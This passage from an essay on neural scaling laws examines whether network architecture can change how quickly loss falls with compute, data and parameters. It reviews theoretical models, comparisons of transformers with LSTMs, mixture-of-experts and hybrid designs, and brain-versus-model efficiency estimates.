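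Sharma and Kaplan think architecture can still change the exponent, but only by changing d, and they expect the best designs to have the smallest d. They cite stronger classifiers, trained by other researchers on the same photographs, that had a smaller d and a larger exponent than their own simple network, though they warn that the comparison is imperfect.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer, Sharma, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) establishes when this account applies. If a network has far more training examples than parameters, or its width far exceeds the number of training examples, the remaining error is mostly random variation and shrinks with an exponent of 1, whatever the data or architecture. In the more usual case, where extra data or parameters let the network resolve finer detail, the exponent depends on the data. Merging the categories of an image collection into fewer,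 broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it strongly. So the exponent seems to depend more on the inputs than on the task.

The exponent also depended on the network. It rose with the network's width up to a point, and it was noticeably better in networks that learned their own features than in networks with fixed, random ones. On real photographs, the relation between exponent and dimension was much less clear than in the artificial tests.

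### Skills learned in order of frequency

The quantization model, which treats learning as the sudden acquisition of many separate skills, also gives an exponent. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a network learns the most often needed skills first. If the need for the k-th skill arises with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then after n skills the remaining loss is proportional to 1/n^α. A network with N parameters that spends c of them on each skill has room for N/c skills, so

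L − E ∝ (c/N)^α

This theory gives architecture a smaller role than any other discussed here. The exponent depends only on how often the text requires each skill, and the network's design affects only c, which is part of the constant. For Pythia, a family of openly available language models, the team measured α as 0.083. With that value, a design that stored each skill in a tenth of the parameters would lower the loss by 17 percent, but halving the loss would still take more than 4,000 times the parameters.

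The mechanism works on suitable data. The team made up 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. In each, a network had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly from the most common to the least, and the average loss fell smoothly with about the expected slope. In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Marcus Hutter had derived a similar law for how error falls as the amount of data grows, though he called his model "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning.

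The test on real language was very weak. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by how similarly the model's parameters affected each prediction. They treated each group as a skill and plotted group size against rank. The theory required a slope of −1.08, and they found −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. α is the steepness of the slope minus 1, so the result allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the loss could therefore take anywhere from 5 times to 30 million times as many parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for network size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

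The conclusion about architecture also depends on the assumption that every skill takes the same number of parameters. Michaud and colleagues admit that skills may build on one another. Suppose later skills reuse parts of earlier ones, so that the number of new parameters the k-th skill needs falls as 1/√k. Then n skills together take parameters in proportion to √n, and the exponent doubles. To improve the exponent, a design would have to make each new skill take fewer parameters than the last, because reducing the parameters for every skill by the same factor would improve only the constant.

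### Packing features into a small space

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) attributes the slope mainly to geometry inside the network. A language model represents each of more than 50,000 tokens as a direction in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so the rest must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Features with overlapping directions interfere with one another, and when a great many features share m dimensions as evenly as possible, their average squared overlap is about 1/m. If the loss comes from that interference, doubling the network's width, m, halves the loss regardless of how common each feature is.

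The team trained a toy network to compress lists of features and then recover them, using a training setting to control how much the features overlapped. When the network kept only the most frequent features, the exponent depended on the feature frequencies, much as in the quantization model. When it kept all the features and let them overlap, the exponent stayed close to 1 for a wide range of frequencies. For example, if the frequency of the k-th most common feature falls as 1/k^1.2, halving the loss requires 32 times the width when the network drops the rarer features, but only twice the width when it overlaps them. Since the data are the same in both cases, the exponent in this toy network depends on more than the data.

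Real models appear to be in the overlapping case. Liu and colleagues measured a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 across four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, parameters grew as about the 2.5th power of width, so a width exponent of 1 corresponds to a parameter exponent of about 0.40. That is not far from the 0.34 or 0.35 that researchers have fitted.

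However, the toy network has no transformer layers, so the theory explains only the loss from representing features, not the loss from processing them. The theory matches real models only if both losses fall at a similar rate, and the authors expect models above 70 billion parameters to be limited more by depth. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analysed a simplified transformer mathematically and found separate exponents for width and depth. With long prompts, extra layers helped only when the statistics of the inputs varied from one prompt to the next, so the returns depended on the network and the data together.

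Architecture can matter more in this account than in the quantization model, but present models already overlap their features heavily and so have the better exponent. Encouraging more overlap, as Liu and colleagues propose, might let small models match larger ones, but it would probably improve the constant rather than the exponent. Improving the exponent would require a different way of storing features.

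### Deriving the slope from text

None of these theories calculates a language model's exponent from measurements of the text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does this for the exponent that describes how quickly a model improves with more training text. Its argument has four steps.

1. The more of the preceding text a reader knows, the easier it is to predict the next token. With n preceding tokens, the uncertainty that more context could remove falls as 1/n^γ.
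2. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as 1/n^β.
3. A sample of D tokens contains random noise of about 1/√D. A model cannot detect links weaker than the noise, so it can make use of only about D^(1/(2β)) preceding tokens.
4. The loss above the floor therefore falls as 1/D^(γ/(2β)).

On this account, more training text helps because it lets the model use words from further back. For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the team measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, it measured 0.265 and 0.94, which gives 0.141. Halving the loss above the floor would take about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and about 136 times as much for the Wikipedia articles.

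The team then trained transformers on samples of different sizes, and the slopes agreed with the predictions within the margins of error. This is a much harder test than the other theories have passed on language, because the formula has no adjustable numbers. The team had to use trained models to estimate γ, since counting every possible context is impossible. But transformers and other kinds of networks gave matching curves, which suggests that γ is a property of the text rather than the network.

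The models in these small experiments could use only a few tens of preceding tokens, while commercial models can take in more than 100,000 at a time and train on trillions. Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether the theory holds at that scale. DeepMind's fitted exponent for text, 0.28, is about twice their Wikipedia figure, but the two come from different text and different formulas.

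The fourth step assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the words within its reach, and whether this holds depends on the architecture. The authors expect it to fail for shallow networks and for kernel methods, which compare examples by a fixed measure of similarity, and expect both to have much worse exponents. But many kinds of deep network may share one exponent for a given body of text and differ only in their constants. That would explain why Hestness and colleagues saw the same slope in different networks.

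But deep networks of this kind may not be the best learners. Convolutional networks improved faster with added data than transformers on an artificial language with a simple hierarchical grammar, because convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position. Cagnetta and colleagues say this may not carry over to real language, but they take it as a hint that some undiscovered class of architectures could have larger exponents than the ones they derived.

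### How much of the cost a new network could remove

The theories mostly describe different exponents, so they conflict less than they seem to. Cagnetta's team explains the returns from more text, and Liu's team explains the returns from a wider network. DeepMind's formula has one exponent of each kind, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for text, so we can ask what would happen if the text determined its own exponent and only the parameter exponent depended on the network's design.

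With DeepMind's published exponents, halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times the compute. If a new design doubled the exponent for parameters to 0.68, it would take about 33 times. If network size no longer limited the result at all, developers could spend every increase in compute on more text, and halving the avoidable loss would take 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times the compute. With the corrected constants that Besiroglu's team published, removing the limit from network size would lower the multiplier from 49 to between 6 and 7.

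So the network could account for most of the multiplier, and a much better network could make further progress with far less compute. That supports a moderate version of Booch's second premise, but not the version in which a sound design would avoid steep compute requirements altogether, because even the ideal network in this calculation needs roughly ten times the compute for each halving. These figures are limits on what a better design could achieve if the text's exponent is fixed, and nobody has yet shown how to approach them.

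### Choosing the data

The exponent for text depends on how researchers collect the text. Hestness's team and Cagnetta and colleagues used unselected samples, which included many near-repetitions of what the network had already learned. Sorscher and colleagues (2022) showed, in theory and in practice, that error can fall faster than a power law if researchers select the training data. Each halving of the error then takes a smaller multiple of the data than the one before.

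Balancing the training data across skills would reduce the amount needed, but returns would still be slow. In the quantization model, the data needed to learn n skills from a random sample grows as n^(α+1), because the rarest skills seldom appear. If the data had the same number of examples of each skill, the amount needed would grow only in proportion to n. With Pythia's α of 0.083, each halving of the loss would then take about 4,200 times the data instead of 8,500. The curve would still be a power law, and nearly as flat as before, so a result like Sorscher's must come from something more than balance.

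For Booch's argument, it matters what "architecture" means. In the narrow sense, selecting data leaves the architecture the same because it doesn't change the network. Booch's broad sense also includes how a system learns, so a system that picked out the most informative examples for itself would have a different architecture, even with an ordinary transformer inside. Evidence that slow returns come from the data therefore helps defend the transformer, but not the decision to train it on whatever text developers can collect.

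## What changing the network has saved

Researchers can also measure directly how much compute a better network saves. They train two designs at several sizes on the same text, plot loss against compute, and compare how much compute each design needs to reach the same loss. The better design may reduce compute by the same factor at every loss, or the factor may grow as the loss falls, which means that the design's loss falls faster as compute is added.

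### The transformer against its predecessor

The transformer is the clearest case of a steeper design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the LSTM (long short-term memory), a leading network for language before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. At each token, learned gates control how much of the old memory to erase and how much new information to add. A word from a hundred tokens back can influence the next prediction only if information about it has survived a hundred updates, whereas a transformer can draw on the word directly.

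The team, most of them at MIT, trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million. All the models used the same web text and tokenizer, and the team tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) separately for each design. The team then subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from every loss and fitted a power law to the best results at 10¹⁶ operations or more.

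The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. With those exponents, halving the avoidable loss (the part above the floor) takes about 31,000 times the compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times with a transformer. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

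Both multipliers are far above the 50 to 90 times implied by DeepMind's fits. Gundlach and colleagues point out that DeepMind used different text and a different tokenizer, and that another team using the same tokenizer as Gundlach's team found exponents of 0.092 to 0.106. The contrast between the two designs is therefore more reliable than either multiplier.

This is good evidence that the network can change the exponent. Hestness's team found equal slopes in 2017, but that was before transformers had spread. Later results conflict. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, while a 2022 study of translation found little difference between architectures.

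The result also gives Booch a precedent. Someone who said in 2016 that the LSTM was the wrong architecture for large language models would have been right, on the efficiency reading. But the cost of training would not have shown this, because language models were still cheap to train. Small tests might not have shown it either. If the fitted curves held with less compute, the LSTM and the transformer would perform equally well at about 10¹³ operations, and the LSTM would do better below that. Gundlach and colleagues conclude more generally that a better design may look unimpressive, or even worse than the existing one, at the scales where most researchers can afford to test it. A successor to the transformer could therefore already have failed a small-scale test.

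The comparison has weak points. Its largest model had only about a fiftieth as many parameters as GPT-2, a 2019 model. The LSTMs had only one layer, though the team checked that two layers did worse. Training also traced each LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens in its window, and this difference may account for some of the LSTM's flatter curve. The team also concedes that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

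### Where a decade of progress came from

In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran these tests to find the source of that gain, undoing the improvements in a small modern transformer one at a time.

Most of the changes turned out to be minor. A newer activation function, the simple formula that each unit applies to its input, multiplied training efficiency by 1.17. A better way of encoding word order multiplied it by 1.44, the standard modern optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) by 1.67, and moving the step that rescales the numbers in each layer by 1.87. Changes to the learning-rate schedule multiplied it by less than 1.05.

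Combined, these improvements saved less than their separate gains imply. When the team undid four improvements together to approximate the 2017 transformer, the older version needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55 times. The team compares undoing a single improvement to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run far worse than the original Model T did, because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

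The early transformer's scaling exponent was 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one. With a difference that small, even a millionfold increase in compute would increase the modern version's advantage by less than a factor of two. So these refinements slightly reduced the compute a transformer needs, but hardly changed how quickly it improves as compute grows.

The team then extended its curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, its figure for a 2023 training budget. There it reconstructed a total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360 times, which is the product of three factors:

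- 352 times from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer.
- 3.7 times from dividing the budget between parameters and text as DeepMind recommended, instead of as Kaplan's team had.
- 2.6 times from everything else, including an allowance of 2 times for mixture-of-experts networks.

On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total gain. Adding the better division of the budget, which does not change the network, raises the share to 88 percent.

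The reconstruction extrapolates from small experiments over almost five powers of ten. If the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. The estimate of how much of the gain came from the two main changes is more reliable than the total, because the same two changes accounted for most of the gain in all the team's sensitivity tests.

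Measured progress depends on the baseline. If developers train one mixture-of-experts transformer after another on growing budgets without changing the design, its efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, because transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do. Its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. Some of the apparent improvement in designs therefore came from using one good design from 2017 at ever larger scales.

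Since 2019, better text has saved more compute than better networks, at least in small runs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined seven published training recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with seven public collections of text from the same years. The experimenters trained each combination with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored it on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. The newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe, which includes the optimizer and other settings as well as the network, reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, far less than the 44 that multiplying the two would give.

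The experimenters warn against concluding that work on the network was unimportant. Large training runs tend to break down, for example when the adjustments to the parameters grow out of control, and many changes to the network matter because they prevent this. A small run that would have stayed stable anyway cannot reveal that benefit. Careful filtering of text may also help small models more than large ones. Still, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests, based on wider evidence, that better data may explain most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress, and that a few changes whose benefits grow with scale may explain much of it.

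### Using part of the network for each token

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through all the main blocks of the network. A mixture-of-experts transformer replaces the large processing block in a layer with many smaller blocks, called experts, and adds a small router. For each token, the router scores the experts and sends the token to the few that score highest. The compute per token depends on the active parameters, which are the ones used for that token, while the amount the network can store depends on all the parameters.

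In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group measured how much compute mixture-of-experts models save. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and fitted a formula for how much compute a dense transformer would need to match each design. The saving grew as the router used a smaller share of the experts, and for a given share it was greatest when the experts were intermediate in size.

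For a budget of 10²² operations, the formula predicted a more than sevenfold saving in computation if about 3 percent of the experts were active. To test this, the team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model finished with a slightly lower loss and scored slightly better on benchmarks. Because both models processed the same amount of text, the saving is roughly the ratio of their active parameters, 6.1 to 0.85, or 7.2 times.

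This is a strong test because the team made the prediction before training the models, although it was also developing a product line based on this design. The design saves arithmetic but not memory, since the machine that runs the model has to hold all 17.5 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as in the dense model. By the team's fitted rules, the best mixture-of-experts model for a budget of 10²² operations is also trained on about 1.8 times as much text as the best dense one.

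DeepMind's formula helps explain this. Extra experts reduce the loss from the network's limited size with little extra compute, but not the loss from limited text. They move a transformer closer to the ideal network described in the last section, whose size never limits it.

Researchers disagree about whether experts make the curve steeper. Tian and colleagues found that the saving grew with the compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and allowed a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this is too low, citing Tian's estimate of 7 times at 10²² operations and another team's estimate of 20 times at 10²⁰. The other team also found that the saving grows with scale, but its larger estimate is for a smaller budget, so the two estimates cannot lie on one rising curve. The estimates evidently depend heavily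 on the choice of experts and dense baseline. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) sets out when adding experts mainly changes the scaling law's constant rather than its exponent.

### The return of recurrence

Newer recurrent networks, including the closely related state-space models, have brought back the LSTM's central idea, a fixed-size memory that the network updates at each token. A transformer with full attention compares each position with all the earlier ones, so its work grows with the square of the text's length. A network with a fixed memory does the same amount of work for every token. The newer networks also use an update simple enough for graphics chips to compute for many positions at once, which an LSTM does not allow. But a fixed memory cannot hold everything in a long text, so these networks have trouble copying passages or recalling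 details. Hybrids therefore keep some attention layers and make the rest recurrent.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, report an unusually well-matched comparison at a large scale. The Allen Institute for AI had already published Olmo 3, a transformer with about 7 billion parameters. The team built a near-copy in which three of every four layers use a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet in place of attention to nearby words. The recurrent layer keeps a table of numbers, S, and updates it at each token *t*:

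S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

Here k is a key, v is the value to store under that key, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves the table unchanged when multiplied by it. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old table to keep. The number β controls what happens to the old entry under the same key. When β is one half, the update erases that entry. When β is near 1, the update reverses the entry's sign, so the layer can track something that switches back and forth, such as whether a count is odd or even. To read from the table, the layer multiplies it by a query, which retrieves the values stored under similar keys.

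Both models trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's final loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with 49 percent fewer. Compute per token was nearly equal, so the transformer needed about 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss and about twice as much to reach the same MMLU score. Merrill and colleagues also ran smaller, fully controlled experiments, in which the two designs' scaling exponents, which describe how fast loss falls with scale, were statistically indistinguishable. So the hybrid seems to need less compute than the transformer, but its loss doesn't seem to fall faster with scale, although the team offers a theory of why a network that can express more kinds of computation should scale better.

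The benchmark results are more mixed than the loss results. After pre-training, the hybrid was ahead on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but behind on code and general question answering. It led in all four areas after a further stage of training on selected text. However, the team used the data mixture from a larger Olmo 3 model for that stage, which made the comparison less controlled.

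On a test of finding and using information in texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and the transformer 70.9. More than half of that lead came from a new way of handling word positions in long texts, since the hybrid scored 76.9 with the transformer's method. The memory saving is much clearer. Each recurrent layer stores about 1 megabyte while the model runs, compared with 16 megabytes for the attention layer it replaced and 512 for a standard full-attention layer reading 32,000 tokens.

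*Every Attention Matters* (2025) compares fitted curves of loss against compute for different mixes of full attention and linear attention, a recurrent form. The hybrids beat the pure transformer throughout, and with large compute budgets, one full-attention layer in eight worked well. A network with only linear attention did about as well as a transformer on most tasks but was worse at retrieving information. Merrill and colleagues list several other hybrids, including Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next, and say that developers have trained such models with up to 9 billion active parameters and on up to 36 trillion tokens. These hybrids still use full attention, but only in a minority of their layers.

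Changing only the proportions of a transformer saves more computation when the model is used than when it is trained. In *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models with up to 3 billion parameters, varying the width of the network and the share of parameters that went to attention. Loss was lowest at an intermediate value of each and rose on either side. Compared with a model shaped like Meta's LLaMA-3.2 and trained on the same budget, their best designs were up to 2.1 percent more accurate and produced up to 42 percent more text per second.

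### What these savings are worth

If training compute keeps growing about 4.5 times a year, a design that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4.5 is equivalent to one year of that growth. The table converts the measured savings into years on this basis.

| Change | Compute saved | Basis | Growth it equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 77 times | Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2017 budgets | 35 months |
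| Dense transformer to mixture of experts | 7 times | Tian and colleagues, trained on 1 trillion tokens | 16 months |
| Model recipes of 2019 to those of 2025 | 3.7 times | Dwarkesh Podcast, at 10¹⁹ operations | 10 months |
| Transformer to hybrid | 1.5 times | Merrill and colleagues, trained on 6 trillion tokens | 3 months |

The savings in these rows overlap and were measured at different scales, so they can't be added together. But they show that the 2017 transformer was not the most efficient design available, which supports the efficiency reading. Savings of this size are worth billions of dollars to an industry that spends hundreds of billions, but they are small compared with the needs Booch complains of. On a logarithmic scale, a sevenfold saving provides about half the increase in compute needed to halve the avoidable loss once. The next halving then takes the same multiple of compute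 as before, unless the new design also has a steeper scaling curve.

The designs that followed the transformer also differ from it less than the transformer did from the LSTM. They all keep attention in some layers and learn by predicting text. The larger savings that Booch has in mind may require giving up one or both.

### Designs that go beyond text prediction

Several well-known researchers have founded companies on the belief that predicting text is not enough. This is a claim about architecture in Booch's broad sense, and usually a ceiling claim, so its supporters talk more about what language models can't do than about how much compute a rival would save. The article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, in the publication Transformer, describes the main approaches.

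Neurosymbolic systems are the closest to Booch's system, Self, because they join a neural network to explicit concepts and rules. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, co-founded Unreasonable Labs, which raised $13.5 million in March 2026 for a system that proposes scientific hypotheses. He compares a language model to "a very, very dense net" in which more data and parameters make the mesh finer but always leave some holes. He wants to add a graph of concepts that the system can revise after training, when a language model's parameters are fixed.

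The company's early demonstration doesn't establish this. By its account, an engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. The article's writer and editor each gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary commercial language model, and got similar designs that looked passable to them, though neither is an expert. Scientists have published work on such lattices for decades. Cao also wants to keep a language model and combine it with the symbolic part, so his approach would still depend on expensive pre-training.

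David Silver wants to build AI that learns without human data. He led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, and in April his new company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised more than $1 billion. He is following the example of AlphaZero, a 2017 program that beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, without training on human games. A general system that produced its own experience would avoid one limit described in the last section, because it wouldn't depend on rare patterns appearing in human text.

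It would still need an enormous amount of experience. Chess games take little computing to simulate, and the rules determine who won, but few other activities are like that. Waymo's self-driving system, which Transformer uses as an example of learning from experience, has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Ineffable has no product yet, and AlphaZero's success at games doesn't show how much computing the same approach would need to produce a general intelligence.

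Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects to making a system predict every detail of what it observes. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build his alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss how it works:

1. One network, the encoder, turns an observation such as a piece of video into a list of numbers that can leave out most of the detail.
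2. Another network, the predictor, uses those numbers to predict the encoder's output for a missing or future piece.
3. Training adjusts both networks to make the predictions accurate while keeping as much information about the video as possible.

If the encoder didn't have to keep information, it could give the same output for every video, and prediction would be trivial. LeCun describes preventing this "collapse" as the main difficulty.

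JEPA would avoid the waste of trying to predict unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf in a video of a tree. LeCun accepts that language models have little of this problem, because a network can assign a probability to every token in a limited vocabulary but not to every possible video frame. His argument about waste is therefore strong for video but weak for text, where he relies on other objections, chiefly that a pure language model does not plan by searching for the best answer.

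It would be hard to measure how much JEPA saves compared with a language model, because JEPA calculates its error on numbers that its own encoder produced. Its loss and a language model's loss are on different scales, so a fair comparison would have to use tasks that both can do. A robot using V-JEPA 2, a version that LeCun's former colleagues at Meta developed, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. That shows the approach can work, but not how much compute it saves.

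LeCun says that reaching advanced machine intelligence is "not a question of scaling up or engineering resources". But he also hopes to train a general encoder and predictor on large amounts of data from many sources, and other companies building world models, which predict how an environment will change, expect to need far more data than they have. Some world models, such as Google's Genie 3, generate pixels, the method LeCun rejects. Oliver Cameron, chief executive of the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose systems are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

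The most useful data for world models is first-person video of everyday tasks, which is much scarcer than text. Start-ups now pay people to strap cameras to their foreheads and film themselves cooking and doing laundry. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was trained on far more text, so a world model that improved in the same way would also need a large increase in scale.

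## The brain as evidence that less is enough

People who believe that a sound design would need far fewer resources are usually thinking of the human brain. Booch, who studies its structure, is one of them. The brain runs on about 20 watts and learns to talk within a few years. Its energy efficiency and its data efficiency are separate issues, because a better chip could close the energy gap but could not reduce the amount of text a network needs.

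### Energy used in learning

A brain that runs at 20 watts for 20 years uses

20 watts × 20 years × 8,766 hours a year ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours

The blog post *efficiency* cites an estimate of 50 gigawatt-hours for training GPT-4, about 14,000 times as much. Later models have probably used more, since training compute has grown faster than chip efficiency.

The post gets a factor of 200,000. It assumes the brain uses 100 watts for 25 years, which is closer to the power of a whole resting body and makes the ratio about 2,000. It then multiplies by 100, because the brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) and GPT-4 has perhaps a hundredth as many parameters. The post concludes that current architectures are "nowhere near optimal". But multiplying by 100 counts the brain's extra connections in its favor. Doing the same work with fewer connections would be an advantage,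 so the ratios of 2,000 and 14,000 are more useful.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 once and could then run as many copies as it liked, whereas every brain has to learn for itself. If 100 million people use a model that took 50 gigawatt-hours to train, each person's share is half a kilowatt-hour, about what a brain uses in a day. Dividing the energy among users makes it easier to justify, but it doesn't make the network learn more efficiently.

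### Energy used in running

The gap is much smaller for a finished model. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, so each token takes about 200 billion operations. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws roughly 1,300 watts, including its share of the data centre's other equipment. If it works at a tenth of its top speed, it produces 500 tokens a second at 2.6 joules each, or about 3.5 joules a word. A person talking at 150 words a minute uses about 8 joules of brain energy per word.

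On these assumptions the machine uses less energy per word, but a model that reasons at length loses that advantage. Writing 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a short answer takes about 13,000 joules, while a person who thinks for ten minutes uses 12,000. A model ten times as large would use about ten times as much. The calculation also assumes that many users share the chip, so that it can fetch each parameter from memory once and use it for all of them. Either the brain or the machine could use less energy, but these estimates don't support a difference of thousands of times.

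### Chips or network design

Some of the training gap comes from the hardware. *The energy demands of computing, human brains vs. LLMs* (2026), another blog post, points out that a neuron both stores and processes information, and connects directly to between 7,000 and 10,000 others. A digital computer keeps memory and processing apart, so it spends time and energy moving numbers between them. The post doesn't measure how much of the gap this explains.

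The factor of 14,000 in energy can be roughly split into the number of operations and the energy used by each. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses passes on one signal a second, the brain handles about 6 × 10²² signals in 20 years. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 320 times as many. Each operation must then have used about 45 times as much energy as a signal in the brain. If synapses instead average ten signals a second, training took only 32 times as many operations, and each used about 450 times the energy.

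So the hardware might account for a factor of 45 or of 450, depending on a fact about neurons that has nothing to do with transformers. The estimate also assumes that one signal equals one operation, which may be badly wrong. Even the extra operations aren't all due to the network, because developers choose how much text to train on.

### How many words a child hears

Hardware can't explain the gap in data. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, assumes that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, figures it calls "ludicrously high". Over four years, that comes to about 105 million words. Current language models typically learn from trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). The Olmo models in the last section trained on about 6 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.5 trillion words, more than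 40,000 times the child's total.

DeepMind's formula from 2022 gives an estimate of how much worse a transformer would predict text if it were trained on only a child's supply of words. With 130 million tokens, or about 100 million words, a network of unlimited size would have a loss of 3.89 and would typically give the correct next token a probability of about 2 percent. With 6 trillion tokens, the loss would be 1.80 and the probability about 17 percent. The estimate for the child's supply is an extrapolation well below the range of the original experiments, and the formula assumes that the network is trained on its text only once.

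The ratio of 40,000 also compares learners that end up knowing very different things. A large model learns many languages and some law, chemistry and computer code, while a four-year-old has learned to talk. The relevant figure is how many words each needs to reach the same ability, which the raw word counts don't give.

### What reaches a child's eyes

Yann LeCun, who is developing JEPA, argues that a child has plenty of data, most of it visual. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about one megabyte a second:

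16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1 megabyte ≈ 6 × 10¹³ bytes

LeCun rounds the child's visual data to 10¹⁴ bytes, which is also his figure for the text that trains a large model. A person would need 400,000 years to read that text. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) describes another version, in which each of two million nerve fibres carries 10 bytes a second and the model has only about 10¹³ bytes of text. By that count, the child has seen 50 times more data than the model. The Next Web's headline, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, also puts the child ahead, but the figures in the article are about equal.

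If the calculation is right, the brain is not an example of learning from little data, and premise 2 loses its best support on the data side. LeCun concludes that text is too narrow a source for learning how the world works. That is a criticism of present architecture in the broad sense, but it differs from Booch's because it implies that a sound design would take in at least as much data as a language model does.

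But bytes of video and bytes of text are hard to compare. One moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, so most of the bytes add little. LeCun replies that this redundancy lets a system learn by prediction. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, wants the comparison to include blind and deafblind people, along with the images that developers use to train current models. People blind from birth are a harder case for LeCun, because they miss the whole visual stream and still learn to talk and reason. They do have touch, movement and usually hearing, but learning a language from 100 million words can't depend on the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data.

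Vision matters more for learning about objects, and children do not learn especially quickly from it. In the conversation between LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that most six-month-olds have not learned that every unsupported object falls, and that ten-month-olds have. At the rate he gives for visual input, a child receives about 12 trillion bytes in ten months of waking life. At about eight months, infants in high chairs systematically throw their toys on the floor and watch them fall. A language model in pre-training cannot choose its next example in this way, and its design would have to change, in Booch's broad sense, before it could.

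### Whether evolution did the pre-training

A common reply to the brain argument is that a transformer starts with random parameters, while a newborn has a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, a fair comparison would count evolution's learning as well as the child's.

The size of the genome limits how much information evolution can have passed down. Human DNA has about 3 billion positions, each with one of four letters, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, and that has to cover the whole body. Specifying 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take more than 100,000 times as much. Even an artificial network with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

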